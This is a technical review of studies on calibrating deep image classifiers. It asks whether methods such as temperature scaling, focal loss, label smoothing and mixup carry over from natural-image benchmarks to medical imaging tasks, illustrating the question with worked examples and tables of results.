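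Early evidence was mixed on whether calibration-aware training is worth doing if the network is recalibrated afterwards. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020), averaging several networks trained with mixup or label smoothing produced underconfidence, because the training and the averaging both lower confidence and their effects add up. According to *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023), other researchers had found that mixup can worsen calibration after temperature scaling. Roschewitz and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 420 models on eight tasks, four of them on natural images, and concluded that label smoothing, entropy regularisation and focal loss are unnecessary when recalibration follows. They used the same smoothing and entropy-penalty strengths on every dataset, so their result is weak evidence about carefully tuned settings.

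*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) introduces a method that adds a penalty to cross-entropy when the network represents images in similar ways but gives them different probabilities. Horowitz and Gal did not build on label smoothing or focal loss because predicting the true probabilities does not minimise either loss. Before temperature scaling, their method's ECE was not especially competitive. After temperature scaling, it had the lowest NLL of all the training methods in seven of eight comparisons on image and tabular data, five of which used CIFAR or Tiny-ImageNet.

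The two findings are compatible because NLL also improves when a model separates the classes better. The new penalty raised accuracy over ordinary training in seven of those eight comparisons, so at least part of its gain comes from better discrimination, which temperature scaling cannot provide.

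## The view that simple methods carry over to medical images

Temperature scaling uses only a network's raw scores, not the images themselves, so the procedure is the same for photographs and medical scans. The view that standard calibration methods carry over to medicine starts from this fact. If networks become overconfident because of how they are trained, regardless of what the images show, a network for X-rays should need the same correction as one for photographs.

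The usual explanation of overconfidence supports this view. Komisarenko and Kull, in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, attribute overconfidence to the gap between a network's performance on its training images and on new ones, which can arise with any kind of image. The same symptom appears in tissue images. In *Calibrating Histopathology Image Classifiers using Label Smoothing* (2022), the ECE of an ordinarily trained network on the MHIST polyp images began to rise after about 30 epochs, much as Guo and colleagues had seen NLL rise late in training on CIFAR-100.

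Gao and colleagues partly support this view. They compared CIFAR-10 with lung CT and concluded that simpler methods tend to carry over better, although some methods that work well on photographs can worsen calibration on medical images. Roschewitz and colleagues go furthest, proposing one set of guidelines for wildlife photographs, mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal images and tissue slides.

### Skin lesions and tissue images

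Carse, Alvarez Olmo and McKenna (2022), in *Calibration of Deep Medical Image Classifiers*, tested standard calibration methods on two medical tasks, classifying skin lesions into several diagnoses and tissue images into two classes. They trained networks with cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss, and applied temperature scaling to each. They also tried replacing NLL with several calibration measures as the criterion for choosing T, and compared the results with two Bayesian methods.

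The choice of criterion for fitting the temperature T made little or no difference. Researchers who report ECE are tempted to choose the T that minimises it, as Mukhoti and colleagues did on CIFAR. If a single temperature can calibrate the network, then with enough data NLL, the Brier score and ECE are all minimised by the same value. If no single temperature can, the best value differs between criteria because each weights the remaining errors differently. The result therefore suggests either that one temperature calibrated these networks fairly well or that there were too few data to reveal a difference. In both cases NLL is the safer choice, since it changes smoothly with T, while ECE jumps whenever a prediction crosses the edge of a bin.

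Focal loss followed by temperature scaling gave strong calibration and accuracy on both datasets. It had also beaten recalibrated cross-entropy networks on photographs, so in this case the ranking of methods carried over. Theory predicts this for the two-class tissue task, because a single temperature can undo almost all of the distortion that focal loss causes. The prediction is less clear for skin lesions, which have more than two classes.

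Carse and colleagues say this finding depends on the focal loss having "appropriate hyperparameters". The main one is γ. If a team has to search for it again on every new dataset, the method carries over without its settings. Focal loss failed on lung CT.

Bayesian methods address a different weakness: an ordinary network has one fixed set of weights, although many other sets would fit the training images about as well. A Bayesian method estimates a distribution over the weights and averages the resulting predictions, which lowers confidence where plausible networks disagree. A common version that needs less computation, the Laplace approximation, does this only for the last layer. Dehghani (2024), in *Evaluating Confidence Calibration in Endoscopic Diagnosis Models*, calls it principled but computationally intensive. Dehghani also objects to temperature scaling because a hospital may not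 have labelled images to spare for a calibration set. Carse and colleagues nevertheless singled out focal loss with temperature scaling as the strong performer on both tasks, and that combination needs only one trained network and one fitted number.

Carse and colleagues used only two datasets, and if two methods were equally good, one or the other would still win on both half the time. They also compared three losses, several fitting criteria and two Bayesian methods, so some combination was likely to do well on both datasets by chance. Their results are better evidence that temperature scaling works on skin and tissue images than that focal loss is the best loss to pair with it.

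### Choosing a temperature for a clinical decision

Two years later, the same group found a purpose for which the fitting criterion does matter. In *Calibrating Where It Matters*, McKenna and Carse (2024) consider a doctor who wants to minimise expected harm. Suppose that missing a melanoma is 12 times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is then worthwhile if the probability of melanoma is above 1/13, or about 8%. An error that moves a probability from 5% to 10% changes the decision, but one that moves it from 60% to 80% does not.

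An invented calibration set of 1,000 lesions shows how this affects T. The network gives 900 of them a melanoma probability of 0.7%, which is about right, since 6 are melanomas. It gives the other 100 a probability of 4.7%, but 10 are melanomas, so their true risk is 10%, above the 8% threshold for biopsy. Fitting T by NLL gives about 1.08, because the 900 well-calibrated lesions keep it close to 1. This raises the 100 lesions to only 5.8%, still below the threshold. A temperature of 1.37 would give them the correct 10%. It would also raise the other 900 from 0.7% to 2.5%, which is wrong but harmless because both figures are far below 8%.

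McKenna and Carse modified temperature scaling to concentrate on the probabilities likely to affect decisions, and this improved calibration at those probabilities on dermoscopy images (magnified photographs of skin lesions). Their finding is consistent with the 2022 result, because the general-purpose measures that Carse and colleagues tried then averaged over all predictions, as NLL does, and so were unlikely to lead to a very different T.

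### Eight tasks and 420 models

Roschewitz and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They were mainly interested in distribution shift, a difference between the data used to fit a model and the data it is later applied to. They trained each network on images from one source and tested it on held-out images from that source and on images from other sources. The table lists the four medical tasks.

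| Task | Classes | Calibration images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray: disease or no finding | 2 | 23,086 from CheXpert | 25,000 from MIMIC-CXR |
| Mammography: breast density (EMBED) | 4 | 43,055 from one type of machine | Five other types of machine, and synthetic views from the first |
| Retina: grade of diabetic eye disease | 5 | 10,715 from the United States | 1,744 from France and 3,662 from India |
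| Tissue: tumour or normal (Camelyon17-WILDS) | 2 | 30,244 from three hospitals | 34,904 and 85,054 from two other hospitals |

The four natural-image tasks were Living17, Entity30, the wildlife photographs and DomainNet. In Living17 and Entity30, the subtypes within each class change between training and testing. In DomainNet, the network trains on photographs and is tested on drawings, paintings and the like. For every task, the team trained six networks from scratch with each of five losses, which gave 240 models. The losses were cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, focal loss, and entropy regularisation plus label smoothing. The other 180 models started from foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad collections of images. Roschewitz and colleagues then applied ten recalibration methods.

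After recalibration, no special loss consistently beat cross-entropy, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the losses for nearly every recalibration method. This evidence suggests that someone who plans to recalibrate a chest X-ray network can train it with cross-entropy.

The recalibration methods themselves also came out level once they had the same data. One of the more elaborate, energy-based scaling, sets a separate temperature for each image. It computes an energy from the raw scores,

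F(z) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

which is low when the scores are high. It then estimates how the energy is distributed among correct predictions (P₁) and among wrong predictions and irrelevant images (P₂), and sets

T(z) = T₀ − θ₁ · P₁(F(z)) + θ₂ · P₂(F(z))

where T₀ is the ordinary temperature and θ₁ and θ₂ are fitted. An image whose energy resembles that of correct predictions gets a lower temperature and keeps more of its confidence. Ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well under shift when the team gave it the same irrelevant images. Only the class-by-class variant of isotonic regression changed the predicted classes, and it tended to lower balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class).

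### Why photographs of textures help

The irrelevant images were photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the eight tasks. The team added about one to the calibration set for every ten ordinary images and gave each a label that spread the probability equally over all classes. On all eight datasets, recalibration methods that used the textures gave the lowest calibration error under shift. The effect was statistically significant and did not depend on how closely the textures resembled the images in the task. Calibration also improved on mammograms, which look much less like the textures than photographs of animals do.

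A small calculation shows how this works and what its drawback is. The earlier calibration set had 100 two-class predictions with a score difference of 2.0, of which 79 were correct, and the fitted T was about 1.5. Suppose we add ten textures with the same score difference. Each is labelled half one class and half the other, so it counts as half a correct answer, and the set now has 84 correct answers out of 110. The fitted T rises to 1.7, and confidence falls from 79% to 76%. On new images from the same hospital, accuracy is still 79%, so the network is now 3 points underconfident. At another hospital, where accuracy is only 70%, its overconfidence falls from 9 points to 6.

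The textures therefore act as a general reduction in confidence, which helps if the shift makes the network overconfident and would hurt if the shift made it underconfident. Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibration on images from the original source was sometimes substantially worse with the textures, on three of the four medical datasets and two of the four natural ones.

Without recalibration, combining entropy regularisation with label smoothing worked best. It gave the lowest ECE on seven of the eight datasets and the lowest Brier score on six, and it halved the ECE of cross-entropy on Living17 and Entity30. Neither technique was as consistent alone. Gao and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10 that two such corrections together made a network's confidence far too low, but their test images came from the same source as their training images. Accuracy falls under distribution shift,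 so some of that reduction in confidence becomes appropriate.

### Where the medical datasets differ from the average

The main conclusions held on both medical and natural images, but several secondary effects varied by dataset. One involves density-aware calibration, an add-on that adjusts the temperature according to how far an image lies from its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. Two others involve ensembles, which here average the predictions of three randomly chosen networks. A dash in the table means Roschewitz and colleagues do not name the dataset for that effect.

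| Dataset | Textures worsened calibration without shift | Effect of density-aware calibration | Scaling after averaging was better without shift | Textures worsened ensembles under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | Yes | Little | Yes | – |
| Mammography | – | Large gain | Yes | Yes |
| Retina | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Tissue | Yes | Worse with two methods | – | Yes |
| Living17 | Yes | Little | Yes | – |
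| Entity30 | Yes | Little | Yes | – |
| Wildlife | – | – | – | – |
| DomainNet | – | – | – | – |

Most of these effects don't follow the divide between natural and medical images. The chest X-rays behaved like Living17 and Entity30, while the mammograms and tissue slides responded in opposite ways to density-aware calibration. The exception is the last column, where all three datasets are medical. Averaging an ensemble's members already lowers confidence, and textures lower it further, so combining the two can lower it too much. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary temperature scaling of each member before averaging. This order was better under shift, though scaling after averaging was often better on images from the original source.

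Ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single models, regardless of the recalibration method. Models pretrained as foundation models were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, both with and without shift. To check whether model size explained this, the team compared a Vision Transformer trained from scratch with one of the same design initialized from DINOv2, a foundation model from Meta. The pretrained one was better calibrated. Among models trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. Recalibration still improved the pretrained models.

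Four of the foundation models were pretrained on general images, and a fifth, BioMedCLIP, on 15 million pairs of biomedical images and text. Knowing which pretraining worked best on medical images would help answer the transfer question. But the team used BioMedCLIP only on the medical tasks and averaged it with the other four, so its separate contribution is unclear.

### What averaging can hide

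The results for models trained from scratch are also averages, over six networks ranging from the small MobileNet to the much larger ViT-Base. Suppose that, after recalibration, switching from cross-entropy to focal loss lowered ECE from 6% to 2% on the three largest networks and raised it from 2% to 6% on the three smallest. Both losses would average 4%, even though the better loss would depend on the network. Such a dependence is plausible, since Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that the best focal loss setting on CIFAR-10 depended on network depth. Roschewitz and colleagues also kept the loss settings fixed, so their finding that "no loss consistently beats cross-entropy" is about default settings and the average network.

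The statistical test ranked every combination of loss and recalibration method within each of 48 pairs of network and dataset, then compared average ranks rather than sizes of error. The more combinations there are, the larger a difference in average rank must be to be statistically significant. With 40 combinations and 48 pairs, the difference must be about nine places, so the test could easily miss a modest but real advantage for one loss. The test also averages over the shifted test sets of each dataset, so in mammography 498 images from one machine may have counted as much as a set of 108,369 synthetic views.

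None of the eight tasks used skin images or CT scans. All four medical calibration sets had more than 10,000 images, which few hospitals could match. The study shows that the standard advice holds for large medical collections, but not how well temperature scaling works with a hundred cases.

### Cervical cells: temperature scaling with about a hundred cases

Two studies of cervical screening images by Albzour and Lam (2026) come closer to that situation. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* used 962 cell images in four classes, ranging from 612 negative images down to 74 of carcinoma. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* used the Herlev collection of 917 single-cell images, 242 normal and 675 abnormal. Both studies started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, oversampled the rare classes during training, and used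 five-fold cross-validation. They fitted T on 15% of each training portion, about 115 images in the first study and 110 in the second.

| Collection | Network | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four classes, 962 images | Swin-Tiny | 0.25 | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| Four classes, 962 images | TinyViT-5M | 0.25 | 8.5% | 0.8% |
| Four classes, 962 images | DenseNet121 | 0.40 | 8.3% | 1.3% |
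| Herlev, 917 images | Swin-Tiny | 0.66 | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Herlev, 917 images | TinyViT-5M | 0.59 | 5.9% | 3.0% |

Every temperature is below 1, so all of these networks were underconfident, whereas Guo and colleagues described overconfidence. Temperature scaling still reduced ECE, which supports the view that the method carries over even to networks without the fault it was designed to correct. On the four-class images, Albzour and Lam link the underconfidence to the extra sampling of rare classes. On Herlev they also trained with label smoothing at a strength of 0.1, which by itself sets the target for the true class at 95%, below Swin-Tiny's 96.6% accuracy.

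The drop in ECE from 7.3% to 0.4% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Swin-Tiny made only 3 mistakes on the 962 four-class images. A calibration set of 115 images would contain no mistakes about 70% of the time, and in that case NLL keeps falling as T approaches zero, because there are no wrong answers to raise it. The fit then stops at the lowest value the researchers allow, here 0.25, which is where Swin-Tiny and TinyViT-5M ended up in every fold. That temperature turns a two-class confidence of 92% into 99.99%. Assigning 100% confidence to every prediction would have given an ECE of 0.3%, slightly lower than the 0.4% after temperature scaling. The networks were clearly too cautious before scaling, but there are too few errors on this task to check whether their new probabilities are right.

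Herlev is the better test because Swin-Tiny made 31 mistakes there and the fitted temperatures stayed well inside the permitted range. Temperature scaling roughly halved ECE on Herlev, a smaller but real gain.

The Herlev study's results on ensembles also differ from those of Roschewitz and colleagues. Albzour and Lam averaged Swin-Tiny and TinyViT-5M after scaling each one, and the ensemble had an ECE of 3.4%, against 2.5% for Swin-Tiny alone. The ensemble was worse in four of the five test parts. The findings are compatible because averaging lowers confidence, which helps networks that are overconfident on unfamiliar images but harms networks that temperature scaling has already corrected on familiar ones. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same weakness on most of their datasets when they scaled before averaging and tested without shift.

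The ensemble was still better at ranking its predictions by reliability. It made no errors among the 73% of images on which it was most confident, whereas Swin-Tiny made its first error after 18%. A clinic that sends uncertain images to a specialist might therefore prefer the ensemble despite its higher ECE, though the ensemble missed 14 abnormal cells and Swin-Tiny missed 10.

### Mixing training images

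Mixup is the other simple method already tested on photographs. *Studying the Impact of Augmentations on Medical Confidence Calibration* (Rao, Lee and Aalami, 2023) compares it with two related methods, CutMix and Cutout, on four two-class medical tasks. CutMix pastes a patch of one training image onto another and combines the two labels. Cutout blanks out a square of the image and leaves the label unchanged. The table gives the ECE of each version.

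| Task | Network | Ordinary training | Mixup | CutMix | Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, 3,297 images | ResNet-50 | 18.1% | 14.2% | 12.9% | 17.3% |
| Skin cancer | ResNet-101 | 16.8% | 10.2% | 9.7% | 19.7% |
| Pneumonia on chest X-ray, 5,863 images | ResNet-50 | 6.8% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Pneumonia on chest X-ray | ResNet-101 | 11.5% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 10.2% |
| Brain tumour on MRI, 3,264 images | ResNet-50 | 34.2% | 36.8% | 12.6% | 28.7% |
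| Brain tumour on MRI | ResNet-101 | 26.7% | 36.8% | 34.9% | 37.7% |
| COVID-19 on CT, 812 images | ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 23.6% | 19.1% | 33.7% |
| COVID-19 on CT | ResNet-101 | 32.4% | 19.8% | 23.8% | 24.6% |

CutMix lowered ECE in seven of the eight cases, mixup in six and cutout in four. Rao and colleagues suspect that cutout helped less often because it removes clinically important regions. But the square they remove covers only 5% of the image, which could hide a small spot on a lung but not most skin lesions. Another possible explanation is that cutout doesn't soften the labels. On natural images, Thulasidasan and colleagues found that mixup lost its calibration benefit without soft labels.

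The skin and chest results are the most consistent, since both mixing methods lowered ECE with both networks. On the chest X-rays, part of the gain came with better classification. Mixup raised the accuracy of ResNet-101 from 87.2% to 93.9%, and a network that makes fewer mistakes has less overconfidence to correct. The MRI results deserve little weight because the test set appears to have had 51 images, when a fifth of the collection would be about 650. Every accuracy that Rao and colleagues report for that task corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 51.

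Even the best skin network had an ECE of 9.7%, far above the 1% to 3% that temperature scaling usually reached on photographs. Rao and colleagues did not recalibrate any of their networks, so their results cannot show whether mixing the training images improves calibration beyond what a single fitted temperature would achieve.

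## The view that results from natural images do not carry over

Sceptics say that calibration rankings from natural images often fail on medical images and sometimes reverse. Examples include the findings that focal loss beats cross-entropy and that Vision Transformers are better calibrated than convolutional networks. Sceptics accept that temperature scaling can work on both kinds of image, but they would not choose a loss, a network or a more elaborate recalibration method based on CIFAR or ImageNet results.

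The best evidence for this view comes from two studies that ran the same methods on natural and medical images. Gao and colleagues compared calibration methods on CIFAR-10 and lung CT, and Hekler and colleagues compared networks and recalibration methods on ImageNet and four medical collections. Both found that some results reversed between natural and medical images. But in both studies, the natural-image and medical experiments differed in much more than the kind of image.

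### Focal loss on CIFAR-10 and lung CT

Gao and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy or focal loss, each with and without mixup. They repeated this on their long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, which has very unequal class sizes and keeps only about a quarter of the training images. They tested each network with no second stage, with temperature scaling, and with label-aware smoothing, which retrains the last layer on softened labels. This gave 12 combinations for each version of the dataset.

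| CIFAR-10 version | First stage | Accuracy | ECE, no second stage | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, label-aware smoothing | Accuracy, label-aware smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cross-entropy | 93.32% | 3.60% | 0.75% | 1.32% | 92.86% |
| Original | Cross-entropy + mixup | 93.83% | 2.86% | 1.57% | 1.87% | 93.54% |
| Original | Focal loss | 92.95% | 1.22% | 0.65% | 1.29% | 92.55% |
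| Original | Focal loss + mixup | 93.26% | 27.92% | 1.66% | 2.40% | 93.00% |
| Long-tailed | Cross-entropy | 72.90% | 20.20% | 2.02% | 6.64% | 77.19% |
| Long-tailed | Cross-entropy + mixup | 74.10% | 1.72% | 1.72% | 5.18% | 81.54% |
| Long-tailed | Focal loss | 72.18% | 12.22% | 2.32% | 7.19% | 76.83% |
| Long-tailed | Focal loss + mixup | 72.93% | 11.48% | 5.37% | 3.69% | 80.82% |

The lung CT experiments split 5,344 NLST participants into five equal parts, using four for training and the fifth for the reported results. A detector marks the five most suspicious spots in each scan, a ResNet-18 converts each spot into a list of features, and a final layer combines the five lists into one prediction for the patient. The experiments left out mixup because it is designed for single images. They also tested the networks on two outside cohorts, UPMC (155 patients, 78 with cancer) and UCD (96 patients,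 52 with cancer).

| Patients | First stage | Discrimination | ECE, no second stage | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, label-aware smoothing | Discrimination, label-aware smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLST | Cross-entropy | 90.71% | 1.72% | 1.72% | 7.43% | 90.79% |
| NLST | Focal loss | 91.53% | 16.16% | 1.54% | 7.39% | 91.54% |
| UCD | Cross-entropy | 74.50% | 10.10% | 6.73% | 31.03% | 74.78% |
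| UCD | Focal loss | 75.20% | 11.13% | 13.50% | 28.37% | 75.05% |
| UPMC | Cross-entropy | 83.50% | 12.60% | 6.53% | 24.23% | 83.70% |
| UPMC | Focal loss | 87.20% | 10.50% | 7.97% | 19.89% | 87.20% |

Gao and colleagues label the discrimination columns "ACC", for accuracy, but the figures are probably AUROC, which they describe as their measure for two-class tasks. An accuracy of 74.50% on 96 patients would mean that 71.5 patients were classified correctly. If the NLST figures were accuracies, the network would barely beat calling every patient cancer-free, which would be right for 88.7% of them.

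Focal loss showed the largest reversal. It cut ECE from 3.60% to 1.22% on the original CIFAR-10 and from 20.20% to 12.22% on the long-tailed version, but raised it from 1.72% to 16.16% on NLST. Taken alone, this result looks like strong evidence against transfer.

However, the theory of focal loss predicts an error of about this size. Gao and colleagues used γ = 2, and the formulas of Charoenphakdee and colleagues give the confidence that a two-class network would output if it minimised this loss exactly.

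| True probability of the predicted class | Stated confidence, γ = 2 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 6 |
| 80% | 63% | 17 |
| 90% | 69% | 21 |
| 99% | 85% | 14 |

For most confident predictions the gap is 14 to 21 points, and the observed ECE of 16.16% is within that range. A single temperature, here about 0.37, undoes the distortion, as it does with γ = 3.

Focal loss lowers confidence on photographs too. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that, for any number of classes and any γ above 0, the network that minimises focal loss is underconfident wherever its top probability is above 50%, unless the true probabilities are spread evenly over a few classes. However, the two networks differed in how overconfident they were with cross-entropy. The CIFAR-10 network was overconfident, and focal loss removed most of the excess. The NLST network's confidence was already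 within 1.72 points of its accuracy, so there was almost no excess to remove.

Label certainty probably matters as well. A CT scan often cannot show whether a nodule is malignant, so many patients fall in the range where the distortion is largest. Focal loss had failed in almost the same way on the two-class film reviews that Mukhoti and colleagues tested, so none of this is specific to medicine.

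The outside cohorts also weaken the claim that focal loss is unsuitable for CT. Without a second stage, focal loss raised ECE by one point on UCD and lowered it by two on UPMC.

A recent retinal study adds a case in which a result from CIFAR-10 did carry over. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* describes a network trained with both focal loss and label smoothing to sort retinal photographs into cataract, diabetic eye disease, glaucoma and normal. The network was right 93.8% of the time with an average confidence of 65.1%, which gave an ECE of 28.9%, and its highest probability for any class was 71.6%. Its accuracy and ECE are close to those of Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which was trained with focal loss and mixup. On both kinds of image, combining two methods that lower confidence lowered it too far.

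### Label-aware smoothing

Label-aware smoothing is a version of label smoothing for data with unequal class sizes. Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition*, found that networks trained on such data are more overconfident than networks trained on balanced data, especially on the largest classes. They therefore smooth the labels of large classes more strongly. For an image of class y, which has N_y training images, the target is

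1 − f(N_y) for class y, and f(N_y) / (K − 1) for each of the other classes

where K is the number of classes. In the simplest version, f rises in a straight line with class size, from ε_min for the smallest class to ε_max for the largest:

f(N_y) = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · (N_y − N_min) / (N_max − N_min)

Gao and colleagues illustrate the idea with three classes of 10,000, 5,000 and 1,000 images, whose true-class targets might be 0.8, 0.9 and 0.96.

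The method first trains the whole network without balancing the classes. It then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on the smoothed labels, drawing images so that every class appears equally often. On a long-tailed ImageNet, Zhong and colleagues found that the balanced retraining alone, without the smoothing, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 45.7% to 50.3% and lowered its ECE from 13.7% to 9.0%. They used only natural-image datasets.

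Gao and colleagues confirmed that label-aware smoothing helps on long-tailed CIFAR-10, where it raised the cross-entropy network's accuracy from 72.90% to 77.19% and cut its ECE from 20.20% to 6.64%. On CT, it raised the cross-entropy network's ECE from 1.72% to 7.43% on NLST, from 12.60% to 24.23% on UPMC and from 10.10% to 31.03% on UCD. They also write that it reduced discrimination on CT, but in their own figures discrimination fell in only one of six comparisons, by 0.15 points.

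The NLST result closely resembles one on CIFAR-10, where the long-tailed network trained with mixup also started from an ECE of 1.72% and label-aware smoothing raised it to 5.18%. The only other first-stage network that started below 2%, the focal-loss network on the original CIFAR-10, also got slightly worse. In both fields, the method worsened the calibration of networks that were already well calibrated, but it improved the focal-loss network on NLST, which started from 16.16%.

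Balanced sampling may explain part of the damage. The test set of long-tailed CIFAR-10 has classes of equal size, so retraining on balanced classes shifts the last layer's predictions towards the test proportions. But only 11% of the NLST patients had cancer. If Gao and colleagues kept Zhong and colleagues' sampling, the second stage would have inflated the odds of cancer about eightfold, turning a risk of 1% into 7% and a risk of 10% into 46%. Because most patients were at low risk, this could plausibly produce an ECE of 7.43%.

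The same explanation does not account for the results on the outside cohorts. About half of those patients had cancer, so balanced sampling should have suited them better, yet ECE doubled or tripled. Gao and colleagues show reliability diagrams only for CIFAR-10, so it is unclear whether the networks overestimated or underestimated these patients' cancer risk. The rise in ECE is the strongest evidence in their study that a method can work on photographs and fail on scans for reasons nobody has identified.

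The CIFAR-10 results already gave little reason to choose label-aware smoothing for calibration. Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than label-aware smoothing in seven of the eight CIFAR-10 comparisons and in all six on CT, so the ranking of the two second-stage methods carried over. The appeal of label-aware smoothing on long-tailed photographs was its gain in accuracy, which did not appear on CT.

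### Temperature scaling on the same networks

Temperature scaling corrected the miscalibration that focal loss caused on NLST, cutting ECE from 16.16% to 1.54%, the lowest for any CT network. The reversal appears only before recalibration. After scaling, focal loss had a slightly lower ECE than cross-entropy on both CIFAR-10 (0.65% vs. 0.75%) and NLST (1.54% vs. 1.72%), which agrees with what Carse and colleagues found on skin and tissue images.

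Temperature scaling lowered ECE in 11 of Gao and colleagues' 14 comparisons, left it unchanged in two and raised it in one, so their tables do not quite support their conclusion that it improved calibration in every scenario they tested. The exception was the focal-loss network on UCD, where ECE rose from 11.13% to 13.50%. With 96 patients, a rise of that size could be chance. Another possible explanation is that the team applied a temperature fitted on NLST to UCD. Correcting focal loss on NLST requires a temperature well below 1, which raises confidence, and some of that added confidence would be unjustified on UCD, where the network discriminates much less well.

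It is unclear whether they did so, because they do not say which cases they used to fit the temperature. For CIFAR-10, the likely candidate is the tenth of the training images (5,000) that they held out for tuning. These images stayed balanced across classes even when the training set was long-tailed, so they included about ten times as many images of the rarest class as the training set did. This balance probably helped temperature scaling reduce the ECE on long-tailed CIFAR-10 from 20.20% to 2.02%, but few hospitals could assemble a calibration set like that for a rare disease.

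NLST had a validation set but no separate test set. If the team fitted the temperature on the validation set, it measured the ECE of 1.54% on the same patients. That would lower the ECE only slightly, since fitting one number on about 1,070 patients allows little overfitting.

The results on the outside cohorts are harder to interpret. Scaling left the cross-entropy network's ECE on NLST unchanged at 1.72%, which suggests a temperature of about 1. Yet it lowered the same network's ECE from 10.10% to 6.73% on UCD and from 12.60% to 6.53% on UPMC, which a temperature of 1 could not do. Either the unchanged ECE on NLST is a coincidence, or the team fitted a new temperature for each cohort. If the team did refit, the outside results show what happens when a hospital recalibrates on its own patients, possibly the same ones used for the test. They do not show whether a temperature from one hospital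 works at another.

### What Gao and colleagues' explanations leave open

Gao and colleagues offer three reasons why the methods behaved differently on CT. The CT labels apply to whole scans rather than individual nodules. Malignant and benign nodules are hard to tell apart even for radiologists, while cats and birds are easy to distinguish. The CT dataset also had far fewer training images.

Their experiments test none of these explanations directly, and the long-tailed CIFAR-10 results bear only on the third. That dataset had three quarters of the training images removed and very unequal classes, but focal loss still lowered ECE, so less data and class imbalance did not by themselves reverse its effect on photographs. However, the dataset still had more than 11,000 training images, compared with about 4,300 patients for CT. Testing the other two explanations would require new experiments,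 such as training on CIFAR-10 with labels attached to groups of five pictures, or on pairs of natural classes that people often confuse.

The second reason is the most promising, because focal loss distorts predicted probabilities most when outcomes are uncertain. But that uncertainty comes from the task, and ambiguous photographs would have it too.

### Recent networks on ImageNet

Hekler and colleagues took networks of several generations and checked whether patterns in their calibration on ImageNet also appear on medical images. The June 2025 catalogue entry for their paper has the subtitle *Foundation Models Redefine Calibration in Deep Neural Networks* and an abstract that covers only the ImageNet results. The paper itself is subtitled *Model Advances and Domain Shifts Redefine Calibration in Neural Networks* and includes the medical results.

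The ImageNet comparison covered three older networks and three newer ones. The older networks were ResNet-50, a Vision Transformer and Swin, a transformer that works in local windows. The newer ones were ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, and BEiT and EVA, two transformers pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. All three newer networks had also been trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes.

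The newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated, and they were underconfident. ConvNeXt reached an accuracy of 86.2% with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, while the Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 3.8%. Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that the newest and most accurate networks were among the best calibrated, so the trend had reversed within ImageNet, even without a change of field.

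Underconfidence is easy to correct on familiar images. Temperature scaling, fitted on a tenth of the ImageNet validation images, cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6% and the Vision Transformer's from 3.8% to 2.1%. Temperature scaling and ensemble temperature scaling barely changed Swin's calibration. Splines and an accuracy-preserving form of isotonic regression did better than both on all six networks.

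The team then tested the networks on 97 variants of ImageNet. They made 95 of these by applying 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. The other two were ImageNet-V2, which is a newly collected test set, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. The older networks became worse calibrated as the corruption grew. The newer networks had low confidence, and their accuracy fell closer to it, so their ECE went down. On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

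Recalibration can remove this accidental protection. Suppose a network is 86% accurate with an average confidence of 77%, and recalibration raises its confidence to 86%. If corruption then cuts accuracy to 75% without changing confidence, the original network is off by 2 points and the recalibrated one by 11. Hekler and colleagues observed this with EVA. At the two highest levels of corruption, its ECE was 1.8 and 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without recalibration. The rise of 2.4 points for the focal-loss network on UCD would be the same effect if Gao and colleagues reused the NLST temperature there. Before recalibration, EVA was underconfident on photographs and the focal-loss network was underconfident on CT.

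### The same kinds of network on four medical collections

For the medical half, Hekler and colleagues used four networks pretrained on ImageNet: ResNet, ConvNeXt, the Vision Transformer and BEiT. They replaced the last layer of each with one for the medical classes, trained this layer alone for a few epochs, and then trained the whole network with lower learning rates for the early layers. They chose the number of epochs and the learning rates by cross-validation for accuracy, and kept the official validation images for fitting the recalibration methods.

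| Collection | Images | Task | Effect of recalibration, compared with natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | Benign or malignant | Smaller |
| HAM10000 skin images | 10,015 | Seven kinds of lesion | About the same |
| Retinal scans (optical coherence tomography) | 109,309 | Four classes | Smaller |
| Children's chest X-rays | Under 6,000 | Pneumonia or not | Smaller |

Hekler and colleagues report ECE as numbers for ImageNet but show it only in charts for the medical datasets, so their medical findings are mainly about which network or method performed better.

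The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four collections, which contain very different kinds of image. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt had been far worse calibrated than the Vision Transformer before recalibration. This clear reversal supports the view that results from natural images do not carry over.

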